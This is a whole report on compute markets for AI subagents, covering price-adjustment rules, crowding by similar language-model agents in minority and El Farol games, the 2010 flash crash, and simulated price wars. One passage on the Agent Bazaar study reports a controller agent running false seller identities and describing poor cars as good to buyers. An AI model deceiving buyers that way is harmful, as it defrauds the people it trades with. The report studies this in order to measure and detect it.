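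| 25% | 25.5% | 26.5% | 26.4% |
| Variable | 5.8% | 12.6% | 4.7% |

The variable rule did best in every column because it used tiny steps when demand was stable and let them grow past 45% during the burst. Small fixed steps did worse than the table shows, because they left the fee far from what users would pay for long stretches of the burst. The simulation did not let users exploit the new rule, and Reijsbergen and colleagues left its effect on strategic behaviour for later work.

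Limits on price changes do the most harm when the price starts far from the right level. Ethereum later added a separate fee for temporary data storage, which stayed close to its minimum while demand was low. According to *The Early Days of the Ethereum Blob Fee Market and Lessons Learnt* (2025), a surge in demand then raised the fee by about 15 orders of magnitude, but the rise took roughly six hours, and the fee was also slow to fall. A higher minimum price would shorten the rise but leave some capacity unsold in quiet periods.

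Learners can also shrink their steps over time. In the example with two equal pools and 0.1 credits of crowding cost per subagent, suppose the learning rate in round n is 1/√n. A market with 1,000 subagents enters the stable range after about 650 rounds, but one with 10,000 subagents takes about 63,000 rounds. If the population grows in proportion to √n, the market may never become stable. The steps keep shrinking after the market has settled, so the market gradually loses the ability to respond when a pool fails.

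Averaging is useful if the operator can simulate the learning process before allocating compute. In the two-pool game, the average share approaches b even when the share varies chaotically from round to round, so the operator can simulate many rounds and apply the average. This requires a good model of the costs and works only while demand stays roughly constant.

### Calculating the price of inference

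An operator that knows how demand depends on price can calculate the clearing price instead of searching for it. Google's chip market calculates it from the submitted bids, so there is no step size to set incorrectly.

Commercial prices for running language models mostly avoid this instability because they don't change with demand. Zhu (2026), in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*, notes that the major providers sell work that can wait at a fixed discount, typically half price, whether their machines are busy or idle. There is precedent for such caution in cloud computing, where Amazon once let customers bid for spare machines but later switched to smoothed prices.

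Zhu designed a controller for a simulated fleet of 512 processors that forecasts demand, sets prices every 15 minutes, and decides which models to keep loaded. Loading a model takes time and interrupts other work, so the controller moves models only when a shift in demand looks likely to last, and uses prices to handle brief changes. Over a simulated week that included a sudden surge and a power cut-back, it earned 7.4% more than fixed half-price discounts did, which was 93% of the extra profit that perfect forecasts would have brought.

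Other recent designs also calculate prices from a model of the market. Guo, Bai and Jin (2025), in *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game*, report more than 95% of the optimal profit in less than 5% of the computing time of an exact solution. *Congestion-Aware Adaptive Routing for LLM Classification* (2026) applies a congestion charge to each query. The charge and the load depend on each other, so they have to be solved together.

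When a price is calculated from a demand model, errors in the model can make the price wrong. Zhu does not claim that the controller is stable. If subagents learned to predict its prices, they could change the demand it was built to forecast.

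## Crowding by similar subagents

In the Huberman–Hogg model, each agent makes independent errors when it compares the two pools, so if the pools are equally good, about half of the agents that reconsider choose each one. Copies of one language model that read the same load figures may instead make the same error and all choose the same pool. This can happen even if the figures are current and no learning method or price rule overshoots.

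### The El Farol problem

The economist Brian Arthur described this kind of crowding in 1994, using the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. Each week, 100 people decide independently whether to go, and the evening is enjoyable only if no more than 60 do. They all know the past attendance figures. If they all use the same forecast, it will be wrong, because everyone goes if it predicts 40 visitors and everyone stays at home if it predicts 80.

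The same problem arises when 100 subagents decide whether to use a cheap server with room for 60. If the same 60 always use it, the server is full but the other 40 never get a turn. If each subagent uses it at random 60% of the time, everyone gets a fair share, but the number using it at once is typically about 5 above or below 60. *AI-Farol* (2026) cites a proof that the equilibria of the original problem are either unfair or inefficient. An operator that owns all the subagents may not mind unfairness, but the system still needs a way to determine which 40 stay away.

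### The minority game

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game in 1997. An odd number N of agents choose between two sides, and the agents on the less crowded side win. They see only which side won in each of the last m rounds, so there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every history. Each agent starts with a few random strategies and uses the one that would have won most often so far.

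The volatility, σ², measures crowding. It is the variance of the total when each agent on one side counts as +1 and each on the other as −1. If each of N agents chooses by coin flip, σ²/N is 1, and 101 agents typically end up about 5 away from an even split. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, reports that in simulations σ²/N depends only on 2^m/N for a given number of tables per agent.

| 2^m/N | Memory with 101 agents | σ²/N |
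|---|---|---|
| far below ½ | m = 2 | far above 1, roughly proportional to N/2^m |
| about ½ | m = 6 | lowest, below 1 |
| far above ½ | m = 10 | close to 1 |

When 2^m/N is low, the game is in its crowded phase, and the agents do worse than if they chose at random. Adding agents doesn't help, because the swings grow in proportion to N.

With a short memory there are few distinct tables, so many agents hold the same one and act on it together. If 100 agents form 10 groups of 10, and each group flips one coin for all its members, σ²/N is 10 instead of 1. *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games* attributes the minimum to agents that use the opposite table. This "anticrowd" cancels much of the crowd's effect when the two groups are similar in size. Giving each agent more tables weakens the cancellation, since fewer agents are stuck with the opposite table. With a very long memory,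 few agents share a table, so they behave much like coin flippers.

In simulations, volatility was the same when random bits replaced the real record of winning sides, as long as all the agents saw the same bits. *Minority Games* (2008) and *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016) explain that in the crowded phase, the recent history doesn't reveal which side will win next. An operator that only checks whether one pool is regularly cheaper would therefore miss the crowding. To detect it, the operator has to look at the size of the swings.

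### Language models in crowding games

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, had 11 language-model agents play the minority game with a memory of three rounds. Some ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

| Pro agents (of 11) | Pro's advantage per round | σ²/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.00 |
| 1 | +0.11 | 0.89 |
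| 2 | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.97 |
| 6 | −0.33 | 1.60 |
| 11 | – | 2.59 |

Flash-Lite agents on their own lost 0.26 points per round, about the same as the 0.25 that coin flippers would lose, while Pro agents on their own lost 0.40. Here 2^m/N is 8/11, or about 0.7, near the range where Challet and Zhang's simple agents do best. There was no shortage of possible strategies, so the crowding seems to come from the model itself.

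The average correlation ρ between two Pro agents' choices was 0.16 when all 11 used Pro. If agents choose each side equally often overall, the volatility is

σ²/N = 1 + (N − 1)ρ,

which gives 2.6 here. A correlation of 0.16 sounds low, but its effect grows with the population. If it stayed the same among 1,000 subagents, they would typically split about 700 to 300, while coin flippers would split about 516 to 484.

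Chong and colleagues also derived the point at which the better model loses its advantage. Suppose Flash-Lite agents choose one side with probability ½ + ε, and Pro agents choose the opposite side with probability q. The two groups' pulls cancel when Pro's share of the population is

2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1).

Above this share, the side that Pro agents favour becomes the crowded one. With estimates of ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, the predicted threshold is 14%, or between one and two agents out of 11, and the measured threshold was 13%. The close match is partly luck, because each setting had only one to three runs of 50 counted rounds, and the prediction could have fallen between 7% and 25%. The loss with six Pro agents doesn't show that they had correctly read the others' behaviour, because six agents that follow any shared rule form a majority of 11.

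In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested older models in a small El Farol game. With four agents and room for two, larger models such as GPT-4 overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing by coin flip would have overloaded it in 31.25%. The runs also differed in their prompts and in how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the whole gap.

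Models don't reliably avoid crowding by reasoning about their copies. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) told models that they were playing single-round games against copies of themselves. Most did well when they had to match their copies' choices, but several open-weight models scored below the game-theoretic benchmark when they had to choose differently.

### How alike different models are

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly. They asked 16 language models and 301 people to name something from a category, such as a city or a colour. Some had no incentive, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to give a different one. The table shows how often two answers were the same.

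| Pair | No incentive | Rewarded for matching | Rewarded for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two models, all pairings | 36% | 52% | 8% |

In their written reasoning, the models often had the right idea, which was to pick something obscure, but copies of a model tended to pick the same obscure thing. How often copies matched varied widely among the models, which date from 2025 or earlier. When they had to differ, copies of DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer only 11% of the time, while copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time.

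Different models also make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers 349 models in its largest dataset, found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors shared by GPT and Claude models, but its sample was too small for statistical significance. In a compute auction, errors like these would make many subagents overvalue the same task or server.

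Adding more bidders does not average out a shared error. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express this with a formula for the variance of the average error among N agents:

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²,

where σ² is now the variance of one agent's error and ρ the correlation between two agents' errors. The first term shrinks as agents are added, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value explained. A single model's remaining variance was 0.021, and even an unlimited number of such models could reduce it only to about 0.010.

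More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, and coming from the same company made no significant difference. The evidence is weaker than 21 independent pairs would provide, because each of the seven models appears in six pairs.

Similarity can sometimes help a market set prices. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, replacing random traders with copies of one model brought prices closer to the true value. But when all the agents read the same false comments, which put the true value 25% to 30% too low, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times what it was with random traders alone. Similar subagents can therefore agree quickly on a good price if their shared information is right, but they still have a problem when one server can't fit all of them.

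### Rewarding successful strategies

Hogg and Huberman's 1991 remedy for chaos turns a nearly uniform population into a diverse one. Youssefmir and Huberman set out the mechanism for strategies that differ in the age of the information they use. Agents reconsider their strategies at a rate γ, separately from their choice of resource. They adopt strategy s with probability η, the share of the total payoff that its current users earn. The fraction f of agents using that strategy then changes according to

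df/dt = γ(η − f).

A strategy spreads when its share of the payoff exceeds its share of agents, as when 10% of agents use it and earn 12% of the payoff. When most agents swing between resources together, those whose information is older or newer than the crowd's can move at a different time and find the less crowded resource. They earn more, so others copy them. As the population spreads over more strategies, the agents stop moving together and the swings shrink. According to *Controlling chaos in distributed systems*, the system passes from chaos to a fixed point through a series of abrupt changes in its pattern of motion.

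Hogg and Huberman also calculated the stability boundary and the minimum diversity needed. A small displacement from the fixed point changes as e^(λt), where λ satisfies

λ + α + αk × (average of e^(−λτ) over all agents) = 0.

As in the delay model, α is the reconsideration rate, k the steepness of the response and τ the information delay. The market is stable if every solution λ has a negative real part.

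The minimum diversity therefore depends on k and on which delays are available. Suppose a share z of the agents has current information. The forces that pull the market back toward the fixed point then have a strength of at least 1 + kz, while the delayed agents can push it away with a strength of at most k(1 − z). The market is stable, however old the other agents' information is, if

z > (k − 1)/(2k).

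With Youssefmir and Huberman's payoffs, k is about 3.4, so oscillation is prevented if 35% of agents have current information. If no agents have it, their delays must vary widely to prevent oscillation. At α = 1, the system is stable when delays are spread evenly from 5 to 45 but not when they are spread evenly from 10 to 40, although the average delay is 25 in both cases. Small differences between subagents may therefore do nothing to prevent oscillation.

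### How selection can undo diversity

The reward procedure doesn't preserve the diversity it creates. Once the market is calm, all the delays are equally profitable, so η equals f for each strategy. Random switching then makes the mix drift, and nothing corrects the drift. In Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations, even with 5,000 agents, the mix sometimes drifted across the stability boundary and caused a burst of large swings. The swings made some strategies more profitable than others again, and the procedure then restored stability with a different mix.

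Faster switching between strategies made the bursts shorter but more frequent. Youssefmir and Huberman also kept at least five agents on every strategy. Without such a minimum, a strategy that lost its last user would earn nothing and could never return under the formula above, even if the market later needed it. Moving some agents to random strategies would also keep every strategy in use, but it would push the mix toward equal shares, which causes more bursts if equal shares are unstable.

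Selection removes diversity more directly if one strategy earns even slightly more than the others in calm periods. If it earns 2% more, the same formula implies that its share grows from 10% to 90% by the time each agent has reconsidered its strategy about 220 times. Its users earn more throughout, so the operator sees only improvement until the market becomes unstable. The language-model market of Qi and colleagues could lose diversity in the same way because it makes new agents from its richest ones.

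### Preferences and switching costs

Permanent differences between agents avoid this drift. Thomas and Sycara compared differences in which resources agents prefer with differences in what it costs them to switch resources.

In the earlier example where pool 1 has twice the capacity of pool 2, the best allocation puts two thirds of the subagents on pool 1, and the two pools then have equal payoffs. Suppose the operator gives each subagent a fixed preference for pool 1, drawn evenly from −0.5 to +0.5 and added to that pool's payoff. At the best allocation, subagents would then choose by preference alone, and since only half prefer pool 1, some of the others would leave it. The market settles with 60% on pool 1. Widening the range to −0.75 to +0.75 makes the market stable at any delay but lowers pool 1's share to 58%. Thomas and Sycara proved that, with infinitely many agents, varied preferences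 move the fixed point and guarantee a suboptimal result.

Youssefmir and Huberman found a partial solution. When agents could also switch between preferences according to how successful each preference was, the mix adjusted until both resources gave the same payoff. But switching brings back selection, and their simulation again produced bursts.

Varied switching costs do not change the fixed point, because no subagent gains by moving when both pools yield the same. For example, if two pools are equal and 60% of the subagents are on pool 1, pool 2 yields 0.2 more. If every subagent's switching cost is 0.1, all the subagents on pool 1 move at once. If the costs range evenly from 0 to 1, only a fifth of them move, which leaves 48% of all subagents on pool 1. In the next round, 4% of the subagents on pool 2 move to pool 1, and the split is almost even.

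Thomas and Sycara proved that the market converges with varied switching costs, again for infinitely many agents. In this idealized market, each round brings any two possible allocations closer together, so they all lead to the same fixed point. In a second paper, *Heterogeneity, Root-finding, and Decentralization* (1998), they used varied responses to imitate methods that a central computer would use to find the right allocation. In simulations, this produced results comparable to the original methods, although the agents did not communicate.

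This remedy is easy to apply in an internal market, because ordinary code can give each subagent a different switching cost even if they all run on the same model.

### Different prompts and different models

Prompts can change a model's behaviour a great deal without making a group of agents more diverse. Mori and Johnson's game had three agents and a resource with room for one. The agents overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds when their prompts described them all as optimists, and in 81% when they were all trend-followers. Three contrarians, all given the same instruction to do the opposite of what they expected from most people, still overloaded it in 70% of rounds.

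Agents can overload the resource even when they act independently. If three agents each request it 80% of the time, they overload it in about 90% of rounds. Cautious agents overloaded it in only 25% of rounds, about the same as agents that made requests at random at a rate matched to the capacity. But cautious prompts often produced agents that rarely requested the resource and went dozens of rounds without getting it.

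Giving copies of one model different prompts reduces crowding somewhat. Ballestero and colleagues gave the models 50 personas based on the age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education of their human participants. Copies with different personas behaved more like people, but when the task required different answers, they still gave the same answer significantly more often than people did. Telling a model that its partner was an exact copy lowered the rate of matching answers by only 2 percentage points.

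Asking the models to randomize worked better. When they first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, agreement between copies of the same model fell from 26% to 12%. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but the models still did worse than people.

Chong and colleagues gave each agent a private random number that it could use as a coin. With six Pro agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. The obvious rule was to choose side A when the number was below one half, but Pro's choices matched it in only 58% of calls, compared with 50% by chance. The paper's formula, which assumes a large population, implies that agents making up 6/11 of the market would need to choose by coin flip about 86% of the time to avoid crowding onto one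 side, so the better model's judgement would hardly matter.

An operator that wants random choices should generate them in its own code. Mori and Johnson found that reversing 15% of the agents' final decisions at random kept their choices more varied than a temperature setting did. Independent coin flips can bring σ²/N down to 1 but no lower, so a large imbalance can still occur in a small market.

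In Ballestero and colleagues' test, using different models cut agreement from 27% to 8%, a larger reduction than using different personas achieved. But in Ross and colleagues' test, capable models from different companies still reacted alike to the same market figures. That test is closer to a compute market, where subagents respond to shared prices and loads instead of naming any city they like. An operator should therefore measure how strongly the models' bids are correlated before relying on a mix of providers.

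Diversity can also reduce performance somewhat. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) compared uniform and varied systems on 48 simulated tasks. The varied systems had a modestly lower peak when conditions suited the uniform ones, but their output was steadier and their worst results were better.

Another option is to leave the subagents alike and change their rewards. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this in a version of the bar problem where agents choose which nights to attend. A conventional reward based on each agent's own enjoyment produced poor results that got worse over time. Rewarding every agent with the group's total eventually led to the best allocation, but this took 1,250 weeks when each agent attended one night a week, because one agent's choice hardly affects the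 total. Rewarding each agent for the difference its choice made to that total led to the best allocation about five times as fast. To calculate this reward, an operator has to estimate what would have happened without each subagent's choice, much as it would to set a congestion charge.

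## Flash crashes and what they show about automated markets

A market can also fail within minutes. In a flash crash, prices plunge and recover almost as quickly, without news that would justify either move. The best-documented case took place in American financial markets on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. An internal compute market is far smaller and simpler, but some of its rules closely resemble ones that caused trouble that day.

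### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, an electronically traded futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Worries about European government debt had already unsettled the market. By 2:30 p.m., standing offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. These figures come from a joint report by staff at the CFTC and the SEC, the two American market regulators, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces in edited form.

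At 2:32, the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas the company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts using some methods that considered price and time.

| Time (p.m., Eastern) | What happened |
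|---|---|
| 2:32:00 | The sell program starts |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 contracts they had just bought, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading in the E-mini for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilizes |
| 2:51 | The sell program ends |
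| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the crash |

The fast traders were firms whose programs traded very often but held few contracts for long. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, identified 16 such accounts in the exchange's trading records. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on 6 May or the three days before. Even combined with slower market makers, who also earn money by standing ready to buy and sell, they never held more than 6,000. They could therefore absorb only a small part of the 75,000 contracts, and soon tried to sell what they had bought.

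Fast traders sold many of those contracts to each other. In the last seconds before the halt, they accounted for about 49% of all trading but added only about 200 contracts to their combined holdings. The regulators called this a "hot-potato" effect. It raised trading volume without attracting lasting buyers, and the higher volume made the sell program sell faster. By 2:45:28, offers to buy had fallen below 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the morning's level.

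The strength of this loop depends on how much trading each sale sets off. If each contract the program sells leads to m contracts of trading in the same minute, including the sale itself, the program sells 0.09m more contracts in the next minute. With m = 5, sales settle at 1.8 times the level that other trading alone would have produced. When m exceeds about 11, sales grow without limit. In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues put total volume during the crash and recovery at about 14 times the size of the sell program, but m was probably lower than 14 because much of this trading had other causes.

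The E-mini fell 5.1% in the 13 minutes before the halt and rose 6.4% in the 23 minutes after it. The program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt, and it sold the rest while the price was rising.

Individual shares had a second crisis just as the E-mini began to recover. Many firms had programmed their systems to pause after large price moves, and some stayed out of the market while their staff checked whether the data was wrong or some disaster had happened. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in another paper titled *The Flash Crash*, cite Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. One-cent trades were possible because market makers had a duty to quote prices at all times, and they met it with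 placeholder offers they never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

### Rival explanations

The regulators blamed the sell program and the already unsettled market. The program was large compared with what the fast traders could hold, but it made up only about 1.5% of the day's E-mini volume, and traders had completed two programs of at least the same size in the previous 12 months. Size alone therefore can't explain the crash. *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* (Kyle and Obizhaeva, 2012) compares five crashes with a formula that predicts how far an order of a given size should move prices. The temporary fall in 2010 was larger than predicted, which suggests that the speed of the selling made it worse.

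American authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing, or placing orders he didn't intend to trade on to mislead others. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-mini market and found that orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had almost no link to later price changes. They think the sell program and the state of the market together are enough to explain the crash. In their simulation, the risk of a crash depends on the ratio of fast traders that use up standing offers to slower traders that buy and sell according to value.

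Another account focuses on the links between markets. Traders could buy exposure to the same index through the E-mini in Chicago or through SPY, a fund traded on the stock exchanges. Normally, arbitrageurs buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other, so a seller in one market can draw on buyers in both. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a third paper titled *The Flash Crash*, offer what they call suggestive evidence that this arbitrage broke down and left the large seller dependent on buyers in its own market. At one point the E-mini was on sale for over 1% less than SPY buyers were bidding. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen adds that the first shares to lose their links between exchanges were also the first to crash. He estimates that the episode cost the seller between $98.6 million and $229.8 million.

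This explanation fits the regulators' account because it helps explain why there were so few buyers for a manageable amount of selling. It would also apply to an operator that runs separate auctions for equivalent processors, if the subagents that normally move work between them stopped doing so.

Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, emphasize "toxic" order flow, in which market makers lose money by trading with people who know more than they do. Market makers may therefore leave when buying and selling become very unbalanced. Their measure, VPIN, estimates that imbalance from trading volume and prices. They report that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the crash, and they propose a contract based on it to help market makers manage their risk.

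VPIN's value as a warning signal is doubtful. Andersen and Bondarenko report in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014) that it reached its all-time high only after the crash. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they calculate that one version had exceeded its level at the start of the crash on 49 earlier days, or 8.1% of their sample, and another version on 26. VPIN also rises with trading volume and price swings because of how it is calculated. When they controlled for current volume and swings, it added nothing to forecasts of later turbulence. Easley and colleagues replied that these criticisms concerned a method they did not advocate, although Andersen and Bondarenko had tested both versions.

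Smaller events of this kind are common. In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues counted more than 18,000 sudden jumps and drops in share prices between 2006 and 2011, each lasting less than 1.5 seconds. They attributed these to competing crowds of trading programs. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) had explained such events more simply, as the result of market fragmentation and a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. One large order can use up all the nearby offers and move the price sharply without any feedback between programs. An operator who sees price spikes should therefore first check whether a single bid caused each one.

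### The same conditions in a compute market

Accounts of the crash differ on what started it but largely agree on the conditions that allowed it. Each of these conditions may have a counterpart in an internal market. Subagents in such a market mostly buy compute, so the danger is usually a price spike rather than a crash.

| Condition | On 6 May 2010 | In an internal market |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that ignore price | The program sold 9% of recent volume at any price | Urgent subagents bid everything they have, or their waiting bids rise automatically, as on Drexler and Miller's escalators |
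| Feedback into further orders | Higher volume sped up the program, and falling share prices triggered automatic sales | Subagents resend requests that are late |
| Liquidity that can vanish | Trading firms paused their systems | Subagents stop reselling reserved time when prices jump |
| Reactions faster than supervision | The E-mini fell by 1.7% in 15 seconds | Auctions clear every second |

Many internal markets lack some of these conditions. If the operator sells all the processor time, the supply doesn't disappear when prices move. A slice of processor time also expires as soon as it is used, so subagents usually can't pass it around the way traders passed around the E-mini contracts. Subagents normally don't borrow credits, so no lender forces them to sell after a loss. If subagents spend fixed budgets, as in Google's chip market, they buy less when the price rises.

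An operator can bring the conditions back by adding features that each seem sensible. Suppose a system's subagents send 90 requests a minute, each for one slice. The operator auctions 70 slices a minute, and subagents with long-term reservations resell another 30. If the price jumps, these resellers keep their slices for the next minute as a precaution. The other subagents bid everything they have for each request. At the end of each minute, they send another copy for every copy of a request still waiting, and all the copies stay in the queue.

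In the first minute, a new job adds 15 requests.

| Minute | Slices for sale | Copies competing | Left waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 5 |
| 2 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 4 | 100 | 190 | 90 |
| 5 | 100 | 270 | 170 |

The queue keeps growing even though the new job is finished or waiting after one minute and the resellers return after two. With 100 slices for sale, a queue of w copies becomes 2w − 10 a minute later, so it shrinks if it starts below 10 and grows if it starts above 10. The resellers' pause pushed it above 10.

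Changing any one of the rules would have been enough to clear the queue. If five requests had dropped out when the price rose, the remaining 100 would all have received slices in the first minute. If the resellers had kept selling, the queue would have emptied in the second minute. Without the extra copies, it would have peaked at 25 requests and emptied in the fifth minute. A person watching the queue might also have stepped in by the third or fourth minute, but if each round lasted a second instead of a minute, the whole sequence would take five seconds.

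### Price wars in Agent Bazaar

Language models may cause another kind of collapse when they set prices. In *Agent Bazaar*, five firms each started with $500 and paid $2 a day in overhead. Each day, every firm's language model set its price and decided how much stock to buy at $1 per unit. An average of 30 customers a day bought from the cheapest of the firms they compared. A firm whose cash fell below zero left the market for good.

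The results below are for customers who compared three firms.

| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Final average price, relative to unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Each row covers only three runs, or 15 firms, but the gap between Sonnet and the other two is large. The Gemini firms undercut each other until their prices were below cost. Once most of them had failed, the survivor could charge much more.

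The paper also tested "stabilizing firms", which used the same models with a different prompt. The prompt instructed them never to sell below cost, to hold their price when rivals cut theirs, and to buy stock cautiously, and it included their best past results. When each customer saw only one firm, having three stabilizing firms out of five kept bankruptcies between 13% and 20% for all three models. When customers compared three firms, more than 80% of the Gemini and GPT firms still went bankrupt with the same number of stabilizers. GPT's rate without stabilizers was lower, at 67%, although with 15 firms the difference could be chance. Gemini's rate fell to 7% when all five firms were stabilizers.

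When customers compared all five firms, more than 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all the firms were stabilizers. The paper's introduction attributes the harm from greater visibility to firms seeing more of their rivals' prices and competing harder. But the experiment varied how many firms the customers compared. If every customer sees every price, the cheapest firm can take nearly all the sales, while the others still have to pay their overhead.

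The simulation's charges make that especially dangerous. According to the paper's profit formula, each firm also pays a daily tax of 5% of its cash. A firm with no sales and no purchases would run out of its $500 after about 51 days. Some of the bankruptcies may have resulted as much from these charges as from reckless pricing.

Training helped more reliably than prompts. Reinforcement learning in simulations of 32 days raised the market stability score of Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, from 0.39 to 0.64 out of 1. As the trained firms improved, survival among the untrained firms in the same markets rose from 0% to 68%, presumably because they faced less undercutting. The training opponents were fixed copies of the base model, so the result doesn't show how the trained firms would cope with rivals that learn to exploit them.

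In the fraud experiment, twelve sellers offered used cars to twelve buyers. One controller ran several sellers under false identities, described poor cars as good ones, and replaced any identity whose reputation fell too low. It took less than 5% of revenue with three false identities and 10% to 17% with nine. Purchases fell from about ten per round to six as buyers grew more cautious. In a market with six false identities, prompting buyers to check prices and reputations cut the fraudulent share by about 30%. Training raised the detection rate from 88% to 92%.

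The same model had the highest overall score of the 20 models, at 0.79, ahead of Sonnet 4.6 at 0.60 and GPT 5.4 at 0.38. The score combines stability, fraud detection, market survival and profit. But the model had trained on the two kinds of market that the score measures, and the other models had not.

The price war in *Agent Bazaar* works differently from the 2010 flash crash, though the paper calls it a language-model analogue of that crash. Firms in the price war react closely to prices, while the 2010 sell program sold regardless of price. The firms' losses build up over days or weeks, and bankrupt firms don't return when prices recover, whereas the E-mini's buyers returned after a few minutes. A price war is closer to the spreading bankruptcies in payment chains.

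The remedies therefore differ. A five-second halt would not help a searcher that sells its results below the cost of its compute, because the searcher would lose the same amount on its next sale. A minimum price equal to the compute cost would stop that loss, and an operator can enforce it in code instead of asking for it in a prompt. However, the tests with five stabilizers suggest that a minimum price would not save a searcher that has fixed costs and no customers.

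### Trading halts

The exchange's halt is the best-known evidence that stopping a market can help. It was triggered when a chain of automatic orders would suddenly move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, or about 0.6%. The price could still fall by more than 5% in smaller steps before the halt began. During the five-second halt, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then reopened trading with a single auction like the one it held each morning.

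CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back and starting the recovery. The timing fits, but other things changed at almost the same moment. Aldrich and colleagues found that public reports of SPY trades had been increasingly delayed since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labeling these reports as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterward. Traders may have returned because they could now tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues describe this as preliminary, and the halt may have been necessary for the data to catch up.

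The crisis in individual shares shows the danger of letting each participant decide alone when to pause. One firm's pause may be harmless, but a market has no buyers if many pause at once. American regulators responded in June 2010 with a trial rule that stopped trading in a share on all exchanges for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. In the compute example, the resellers' precaution had a similar effect to the firms' pauses. It would be safer for the operator to halt the whole auction than to give each subagent its own rule for leaving.

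A halt can also make a compute market worse, because requests keep arriving. If the operator halted the market for the third minute of that example, 150 copies would be waiting by the end of the minute, and 390 would compete in the fourth. The operator would also have to stop the extra copies, and that alone would make the halt unnecessary, because the 10 spare slices a minute would clear the queue of 30 in three minutes.

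A trading halt wastes computing time if processors go idle when their current slices run out. A five-second halt affecting 1,000 processors could waste up to 5,000 processor-seconds, and an interrupted language-model task may have to start again. The operator can avoid most of this by letting subagents keep their processors at the last price until the auction reopens. Urgent new work still has to wait, and it is most likely to arrive when the market is under stress.

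False alarms make halts more disruptive. Easley and colleagues once gave the example of a rule that would halt trading whenever VPIN passed its 90% level, and Andersen and Bondarenko calculated that one version would have halted trading more than once a week. A weekly halt of five seconds is trivial. If a person had to spend half an hour reviewing each halt, the market would be closed for only about 0.3% of the time, but probably during some of its busiest half-hours.

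### Price limits and batch auctions

A price limit lets trading continue but blocks trades outside a set range. The regulators suggested one after the crash to prevent absurd trades like the one-cent sales of Accenture. By their figures, more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, so a 10% limit would have blocked the worst trades and affected few others. This is only a rough estimate, because traders would have behaved differently if they had known about the limit.

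Price limits do more harm when the price should move, as the slow rise of Ethereum's data-storage fee showed. A compute market has the same problem when its price reaches the upper limit. If 150 requests bid the maximum price for 100 slices, the price can't determine which 50 should wait, so the operator needs another rule, such as giving priority to work that users are waiting for.

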